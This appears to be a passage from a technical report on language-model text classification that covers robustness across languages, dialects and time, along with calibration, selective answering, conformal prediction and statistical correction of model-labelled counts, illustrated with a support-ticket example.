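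A linguistic category can be even harder to convey by name. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, asked models to find Turkish light-verb constructions, in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The Turkish for "Ali inspired Ayşe", literally "Ali gave Ayşe inspiration", is a light-verb construction, but "Ali gave Ayşe a pen" is not.

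They wrote 147 test sentences. A third contained a light-verb construction, a third used the same verbs literally, and a third were unrelated. The table shows how many constructions each model found and how many of the other sentences it wrongly flagged, first with instructions alone and then with several solved examples.

| Model | Found, no examples | Wrongly flagged | Found, with examples | Wrongly flagged |
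|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 43 of 49 | 43 of 98 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 42 of 49 | 16 of 98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 of 49 | 11 of 98 | 35 of 49 | 7 of 98 |

Without examples, the models were 63–67% accurate overall. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 67%. Two versions of BERTurk, a much smaller Turkish model fine-tuned on labelled sentences, found 33 and 39 of the 49 constructions, and each wrongly flagged 10 sentences.

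A few examples couldn't have taught the language models Turkish, so their rapid improvement suggests that they could already process the language well enough and that the examples showed them what to look for. Llama's result is less impressive because it also began to flag nearly half of the sentences without the construction.

The test sentences were new to BERTurk as well, because its labels came from existing collections of Turkish sentences. Its F1 score was about 0.75 on held-out sentences from those collections, and the two versions scored about 0.72 and 0.80 on the new ones. BERTurk therefore seems to have performed well despite the change of source, although a high F1 score was easier to reach on the new test because light-verb constructions made up a third of it, compared with only about 12% of the original collections. Karakaş and Şimşek treat the comparison with language models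 as suggestive, since BERTurk had task-specific training. The language models were also fairly small.

### Languages and dialects

The loss from an unfamiliar language varies greatly between models. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, compiled results for prompted models in English and 14 African languages:

| Model | Intents, English | Intents, African average | Topics, English | Topics, African average |
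|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.0 | 31.4 | 89.3 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.6 | 55.2 | 87.3 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.6 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 84.8 |

Gemma 2 lost 53 points on intent classification, while GPT-4.1 lost 3. In English, they were 4 points apart, so the company would have learned almost nothing from an English test about which model could sort tickets in Hausa or Yoruba. All four models are now old, and current ones may have narrowed the gap further.

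A model can score well on average and still do poorly in smaller languages. African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web text that excludes English, and that share is split unevenly among them. On a topic classification test covering many languages, GPT-4o averaged 74.9% accuracy in African languages and 88.2% in those of western, northern and southern Europe.

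Labelled examples can help in very small languages, whether they go into a prompt or a training set. *Ibom NLP* (Kalejaiye, Beyene and colleagues, 2025) introduced a topic dataset for Efik and three other languages from the same part of Nigeria, with 701 training sentences and 204 test sentences in each. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of labelled examples in the prompt and eventually exceeded that of a fine-tuned multilingual model. The fine-tuned models also lacked prior knowledge of some of these languages, because even the best-covered ones had been pretrained on only one or two of the four.

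The number of labelled examples a classifier needs depends on the task. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters, without pretraining, for 28 tasks in African languages. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to reach most of its full accuracy on news topics, but classifying the sentiment of tweets took thousands. A classifier trained in one language was of little use in another unless the languages shared a script or vocabulary, or had similar label frequencies.

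Dialects can cause trouble even when the standard language is well covered. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) measured how unfamiliar a text is to a model in bits per character. If the model assigns a text of N characters the probability P(text), then

bits per character = −log₂ P(text) / N

A 20-character message with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ has 2 bits per character. Dialect texts generally had higher values than the same content in standard German, Italian or Arabic, which means the model predicted them less well.

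*Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested intent classification in German and Bavarian and topic classification in German and Swiss German. It found that results for the standard language don't necessarily hold for a closely related dialect. A company with customers in Munich would therefore need some Bavarian messages in its test set.

### New sources and styles

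A trained classifier can learn to rely on features of its training data that have nothing to do with the categories. Suppose most of the company's old billing tickets came through a web form that adds an order number. The classifier might learn to associate order numbers with billing, then fail on phone transcripts that don't include them. A zero-shot prompt contains no old tickets, so the model can't learn this particular association from them.

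Detectors of AI-written text, for example, can do worse on unfamiliar data. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa model matched or beat specialised detectors when the training and test texts came from the same benchmark, but did worse on other benchmarks. Training it on several benchmarks at once helped, but its performance on a new one was still far below normal.

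In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared 22 zero-shot models on phone transcripts from the communications company Dialpad. They used private data partly because public datasets may be contaminated. With 30 possible labels for each task, Jev was 79.8% accurate at identifying why a customer had called and 52.7% accurate at identifying the outcome. The best scores of any model were 82.7% and 55.2%.

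These scores are well below Jev's 92.1% on CLINC150's 150 categories, but we can't attribute the gap to style or contamination alone. Calls are longer and messier than one-line requests, and their outcome may be ambiguous. Using a private test set avoids contamination, but the labels came from the company's stored records and some may be wrong, since nobody documented how they were assigned. Laskar and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the calls, so their results don't show how much labelled transcripts would help.

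### Events after the training data ends

New events bring new names and subjects. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of time by training a separate small language model on web text from each year. If L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

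This drop in performance grew steadily with the number of years between training and testing. It was also larger for models trained on older text and tested on newer text than for the reverse, and a deployed classifier always handles text newer than its training data.

A higher prediction error doesn't always mean more wrong answers. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting scientific citations for more recent papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news. Across 19 open models and 12 dated tasks, including patent classification and biomedical texts, the latest year's score predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. The company should therefore test its sorter on last month's tickets rather than on a sample from the past five years.

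Recent labels were also more useful for training. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labels from either the latest year alone or all earlier years. Training on the latest year's labels raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.63 percentage points.

Sudden events may cause larger losses. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of trained sentiment models fell by up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election. Such posts may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to their date, so these figures don't isolate the effect of time.

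Sometimes the right answer changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites research on medical claims whose verdicts changed as new evidence appeared. A model that learned the old verdict could confidently return the outdated label. A prompted classifier is easier to update, because a company can add a new product name or rule to a label definition in minutes. A trained classifier needs new labelled examples, and some of its old ones may now have the wrong labels.

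### Which kind of classifier loses more?

A classifier that loses more accuracy on unfamiliar data can still be the more accurate one. Suppose a trained classifier falls from 95% on typed tickets to 84% on phone transcripts, while a prompted model falls from 80% to 76%. The trained classifier has lost almost three times as much, but it is still 8 points ahead on the transcripts.

Comparing the losses of a trained and a prompted classifier requires four scores, one for each classifier before and after the same shift. Most of the studies above provide only one or two. The AI-text detectors and sentiment models show that trained classifiers can lose a lot, and Gemma 2's 53-point gap on intents shows that prompted models can too. But these results come from different tasks and shifts, so they don't show which approach loses more.

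Two studies compared trained and zero-shot classifiers on texts from a different source than the trained model's data, and the trained model did better in both. BERTurk beat the zero-shot models on newly written Turkish sentences, and the genre classifier tested by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues beat prompted models even in languages for which it had no labelled training examples. Both tasks depend on definitions that are hard to guess from a label name, which favours training. For an ordinary category like "billing", a capable prompted model might well do better.

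The company could test this on its own tickets by labelling 300 typed messages and 300 call transcripts and running both classifiers on all of them. If one classifier's accuracy fell from 90% on the messages to 80% on the transcripts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. This sample would reveal a serious problem with the transcripts, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a loss of 8 points from one of 10.

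## How can a user tell which labels to trust?

The company's classifier will send some tickets to the wrong team, and the company can't tell which ones from the labels alone. A probability attached to each label helps if it matches how often labels with that probability are right. The company can then act on the labels with high probabilities and give the other tickets to an employee. For overall figures, such as the share of tickets about accounts, it can estimate the classifier's errors from a sample and correct the figure.

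### What makes a probability calibrated?

A model's probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are right, and the same holds for every other probability. Prior correction is also often called calibration, but it serves a different purpose.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. The software sorts N labelled test tickets into B bins by the probability of the chosen label, then compares each bin's average probability c with its accuracy a:

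ECE = (n₁/N) × |c₁ − a₁| + … + (n_B/N) × |c_B − a_B|

Here n is the number of tickets in a bin. Suppose the company tests 500 tickets:

| Probability of the chosen label | Tickets | Average probability | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 350 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.062. The model is overconfident in every bin.

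A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the probabilities help a user tell right labels from wrong ones. If 70% of tickets are about billing, a program that labels every ticket "billing" with a probability of 0.70 has an ECE of zero, even though it gives right and wrong labels the same probability.

A few hundred labelled examples can often reduce calibration error. Šuppa and Kopčan fitted a single temperature for Jev on 400 examples and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.206 to 0.048. This works even if a service returns only probabilities, because raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them so they sum to 1 has the same effect as dividing the underlying scores by the temperature τ. Accuracy doesn't change, because the labels keep their order.

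### Where does a confidence figure come from?

A user can read the label probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence, or run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals aren't interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

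Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, compared all three on 96,800 journal articles. GPT-4o mini graded each article from one to four stars, the scale of the UK's national research assessment. Averaging several grades for an article was already known to work better than using one. Weighting the possible grades by their token probabilities worked slightly better still and cost less. Asking the model to write a percentage for each grade made the results substantially worse. The official grades for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers compared the model's grades with university department averages. Their test measures how well the scores rank articles, not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

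Research is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence is a better guide than its token probabilities. According to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), stated confidence is usually worse for models trained with reinforcement learning. But other experiments found that it was the better guide for models tuned on human preferences.

A user can check whether repeated runs agree using only the model's text, but like a vote over several templates, this check misses mistakes that the model repeats. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes comparing answers from different models as a remedy, since different models often make different mistakes. Repeating a request adds little information for a typed decision model. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed, and almost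 all of those already had low confidence.

### A benchmark of automated gates

In October 2026, Rafe and Das published the most direct comparison of these options, *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They studied automated gates, where a program asks a model to choose an option and acts on the answer without a person checking it. They tested eight versions of six decision models, four open language models with 14 to 31 billion parameters, and classifiers trained on each task's labels.

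The decision models and language models received the same requests, with neutral codes in place of label names. The main tasks were 2,000 decisions in simulated workflows such as invoice processing, 600 CLINC150 requests with all 150 intents listed, and about 2,000 social science texts. Another model produced the reference labels for the workflows, so accuracy on the workflow decisions means agreement with that model.

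The table shows the ECE of several models with their default settings. "Stated" means that the model wrote a probability for each option.

| Model | Workflows | CLINC150 | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.251 |
| Kev 9B | 0.087 | 0.377 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, label probabilities | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, stated | 0.126 | 0.023 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 4 31B, label probabilities | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.409 |
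| Gemma 4 31B, stated | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.258 |

Jev was close to calibrated on workflows and intents but far from it on social science. A vendor's claim that a model is calibrated is therefore weak evidence that it will be calibrated on a new task.

Gemma's label probabilities and stated probabilities gave the same workflow and intent labels almost every time, so they differ mainly in confidence. The top option's label probability was at least 0.999 on 78% of workflow decisions, although only 74% of Gemma's workflow choices were right. Stated probabilities worked better than label probabilities for Gemma, but they worked worse for Qwen on workflows.

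Qwen's stated result on CLINC150 looks better than it is. In 160 of 600 replies, the model added a description to each option's code, and the scoring program couldn't read those replies. Rafe and Das treated each one as giving all 150 options the same probability, so it counted as a wrong answer with almost no confidence, which hardly raises the ECE.

Kev's error on CLINC150 comes from a stored temperature of 2.30, which its developer fitted on questions with few options. With 150 options, that temperature made the probabilities much too low. At a temperature of 1, the ECE would have been 0.051.

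On two further datasets, models trained on labelled examples were better calibrated and more accurate than Jev. On BANKING77, a fine-tuned DeBERTa had an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.073 for Jev. On emotions in Reddit comments, the figures were 0.110 and 0.203.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, the software accepts a ticket's label only if the label's probability reaches a threshold, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of tickets it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold raises coverage but usually raises risk too.

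Rafe and Das aimed for a risk of 5% and chose thresholds in three ways. These are the results for Jev:

| Basis for the threshold | CLINC150 coverage | Risk | Workflow coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test items themselves | 93% | at most 5% | 13% | at most 5% |
| Separate labelled data | 93% | 4.9% | 17% | 5.8% |
| Separate data, with a guarantee | 53% | 0.9% | 8% | – |

Jev could handle almost all the intent requests at this risk, but few of the workflow decisions. A threshold chosen on separate data can also miss its target, as happened with the 5.8% result.

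The guarantee comes from a method called Learn-then-Test. The researchers fixed 50 thresholds in advance and tested whether the labelled data ruled out a risk above 5% at each one. They made the test stricter to account for the 50 attempts, then used the lowest threshold that passed. The risk on new decisions of the same kind is then at most 5%, with at least 90% confidence. On CLINC150, this safety margin reduced Jev's coverage by 40 points. No threshold passed for Gemma's label probabilities, because nearly all of them were close to 1.

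On the social science texts, confidence was almost no help in telling which labels to trust. Even among the most confident tenth of answers, every decision model got at least a fifth wrong.

A threshold that controls errors on valid requests may still let out-of-scope requests through. In the CLINC150 test, Jev's threshold accepted 31% of the out-of-scope requests. Adding an explicit out-of-scope option and setting the threshold again lowered this to 19.5%, with almost the same coverage of valid requests.

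If a stronger model handles the tickets below the threshold, the combined accuracy is

A = A₁ + e × d

where A₁ is the first model's accuracy alone, e is the share of tickets it passes on, and d is the second model's lead in accuracy on those tickets. When Jev passed 26% of CLINC150 requests to Gemma, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 94.2%, so Gemma's lead on them was about 11 points. This matched Gemma's accuracy alone at 64% of its cost.

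Selective answering can also make a model look better than it is in comparisons. On three test sets where Jev was less accurate than the published method, Šuppa and Kopčan could usually raise Jev's accuracy to the published figure by letting it answer only 41–87% of the items. But the published methods had answered every item, including the hard ones.

### Do Jev's probabilities obey the rules of probability?

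Calibration is measured over many tickets, so a well-calibrated model can still give contradictory probabilities for a single one. If a model gives "this ticket is about billing" 0.7 and "this ticket is not about billing" 0.6, the two add up to 1.3 when they should add up to 1. The company's decision would then depend on how it phrased the question.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev for such contradictions in September, using 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Each item had three labels, exactly one of which applied. The researchers asked Jev whether each label was right, whether it was not right, and whether one of the other two was right. They also asked it to choose among all three. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares Jev's answers with each other.

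They put the same questions to Qwen3.8 27B and read its answers both from first-token probabilities and from probabilities it wrote out. The table covers 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

| Measure | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
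| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's stated probabilities came closest to summing to 1 on average, but their error was about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. Qwen's were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but those errors were large. Qwen also gave a probability of either 0.05 or 0.95 in 70% of cases, which leaves a user few useful choices of threshold.

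Jev tended to give single labels too much probability. When each of the three labels had its own question, their probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. The probability for a label also differed by 0.09 on average between a yes/no question and a choice question. The company therefore needs a separate threshold for each type of question.

The contradictions were mostly in uncertain answers. The average error was 0.142 when Jev's probability for a label was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it was near 0 or 1. Some of the error may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording, because the probabilities for two ways of saying that a label doesn't apply differed by 0.060.

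Consistent probabilities can still be uninformative. A program that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third would pass every check. A model can also be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, as the tests with misleading label names showed.

### Returning several labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The company chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and needs n labelled tickets that the model hasn't trained on:

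1. For each labelled ticket, record the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest, and take the one in position α × (n + 1), rounded down, as the cutoff.
3. For each new ticket, return every label whose probability is at least the cutoff.

With 99 labelled tickets and α = 10%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest probability. If the cutoff is 0.12 and the model gives a new ticket 0.78 for "billing", 0.17 for "account" and 0.06 for "technical", the set contains "billing" and "account". Over many tickets, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right label on average. The guarantee doesn't apply to each category separately, so it can hold overall even if the sets usually miss a rare category.

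The method works even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces large sets of labels, which are less useful. For example, if there are only three teams, a set containing all three doesn't help an employee decide where to send a ticket.

Rounding can also make the sets useless, which explains Jev's score of zero on CLINC150 in the study by Šuppa and Kopčan. The published method they followed allows 1% of sets to miss the right intent. On 1.8% of the labelled requests, more than the method allows, Jev was confidently wrong and its probability for the right intent rounded to 0.00. The cutoff therefore fell to zero and every set contained all the intents, even though Jev's top choice was right 92.6% of the time. Microsoft-Decision-1 doesn't round to two decimals, and its sets contained exactly one intent for 84.9% of the requests.

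### When new tickets differ from the labelled ones

Fitted temperatures, thresholds and conformal sets all rely on labelled data that resemble the later inputs. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new tickets is equally likely. This assumption fails if the company later adds phone transcripts. The model might give the right label a probability below the 0.12 cutoff on 25% of the transcripts, compared with 10% of the typed tickets. The conformal sets would then contain the right label for only 75% of the transcripts, and nothing in the output would show the drop. If a ticket is out of scope, no set of the listed labels can contain the right one.

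*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's stated confidence was less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions than on familiar ones. The researchers had the model answer each question several times and averaged the confidence it stated in the runs that gave the most common answer. The ECE was 0.18 on familiar questions and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training to improve calibration reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18.

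The company can't detect this problem from the confidence figures alone. It needs labels for tickets from each new source, and fresh labels from time to time for tickets from the old sources.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest check is for staff to label a random sample of tickets without seeing the model's answers. If the model's labels are right for 170 of 200 tickets, its accuracy is 85%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The sample has to be random because checking only low-confidence tickets makes the classifier look worse than it is and misses its confident mistakes.

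Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the totals are right. Suppose 10% of 10,000 tickets are about accounts, and the classifier finds 90% of these (its sensitivity) and keeps the account label off 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Labelled "account" | Labelled otherwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| About something else | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

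The classifier labels 13.5% of tickets as being about accounts. The 450 false labels outnumber the 100 missed tickets because far more tickets are about something else.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

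For the account tickets, this is

(0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10

With these error rates, the uncorrected count is too high if fewer than a third of the tickets are about accounts and too low if more are.

In practice, the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its sample. If it labels 200 random tickets by hand, only about 20 will be about accounts. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then implies a margin of error of about 3.8 points around the corrected 10%. Counting the account tickets in the sample and ignoring the classifier gives a margin of about 4.2 points, so the 10,000 model labels make the estimate only slightly more precise here.

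The correction works badly for a weak classifier because it becomes unstable as its denominator approaches zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the denominator would be 0.10, and any error in the reported share would grow tenfold.

### Correcting with the sample directly

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the model's average over all the tickets and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample:

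estimate = model's share in all tickets + (human share in sample − model's share in sample)

Suppose the model labels 15% of the sampled tickets "account" and the staff label 11%. The estimate is 13.5% + (11% − 15%) = 9.5%. With a random sample, the method is right on average no matter how inaccurate the model is, and a more accurate model only narrows the margin of error.

This holds only if the sample comes from the tickets the company is counting. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the sample has a different mix of categories, while the sensitivity and specificity correction doesn't. The correction avoids this bias only if the classifier's error rates stay the same, which is unlikely if the new tickets are phone transcripts.

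The same idea works for comparisons, such as whether one country sends more account tickets than another. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, replace each text's label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (S / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the model's prediction, Y is the human label, π is the text's chance of being in the sample, and S is 1 for sampled texts and 0 for the rest. If the company samples 2% of its tickets, each error it finds counts 50 times, to account for similar errors in the tickets nobody checked.

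Wang and Li tested whether g should be the model's full probability or only its chosen label. They used three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on three datasets covering opinion in news, hate speech and protests, each with 300 to 500 human judgements. Using probabilities reduced the estimation error by 3% to 21% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without human correction, probabilities helped in only five of the nine.

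On hate speech and protests, correcting the labels the language model chose gave a larger error than using the human labels alone in all six combinations. The most reliable method used the human labels to fit a small statistical model that predicts them from the language model's probabilities. This method had a smaller error than human labels alone in all nine combinations.

### How labelling choices change research conclusions

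Comparisons between groups can be wrong even if a classifier is accurate overall. Suppose 10% of both English and German tickets are about accounts, but the classifier finds 90% of the English ones and 70% of the German ones. With a specificity of 95% in both languages, it labels 13.5% of English tickets and 11.5% of German tickets as being about accounts. With 10,000 tickets in each language, this false difference is statistically significant, and labelling more tickets with the same classifier would make it look more certain.

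Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of error changes a research result. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one they reached with human labels.

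About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models and 50% with the smallest, averaged with equal weight on hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random conclusions would have been wrong 62% of the time. High accuracy did not prevent errors, as one essay-labelling task had an F1 score of 0.93 in some set-ups and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

A researcher could also choose a model and prompt to get a desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. Even with only the seven best models, false differences were possible in 69.7% of cases.

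These figures partly depend on how the study defines an error. A very small change in the labels can move a result across the usual significance threshold, and error rates reached about 70% near that threshold. The human-label results are also estimates. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are old, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors. But however accurate the labels were, the English and German example would still mislead if the remaining errors differed between the groups and the sample was large enough.

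Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave the best protection against false positives, meaning reported differences that don't exist. With 100 human labels alone, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also lowered this rate, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

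This looks less favourable to corrected model labels than the results of Wang and Li, who used newer models and measured the size of the estimation error instead of whether a result reached significance. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers settle on the model, prompt and settings before starting the analysis, and report every combination they tried.
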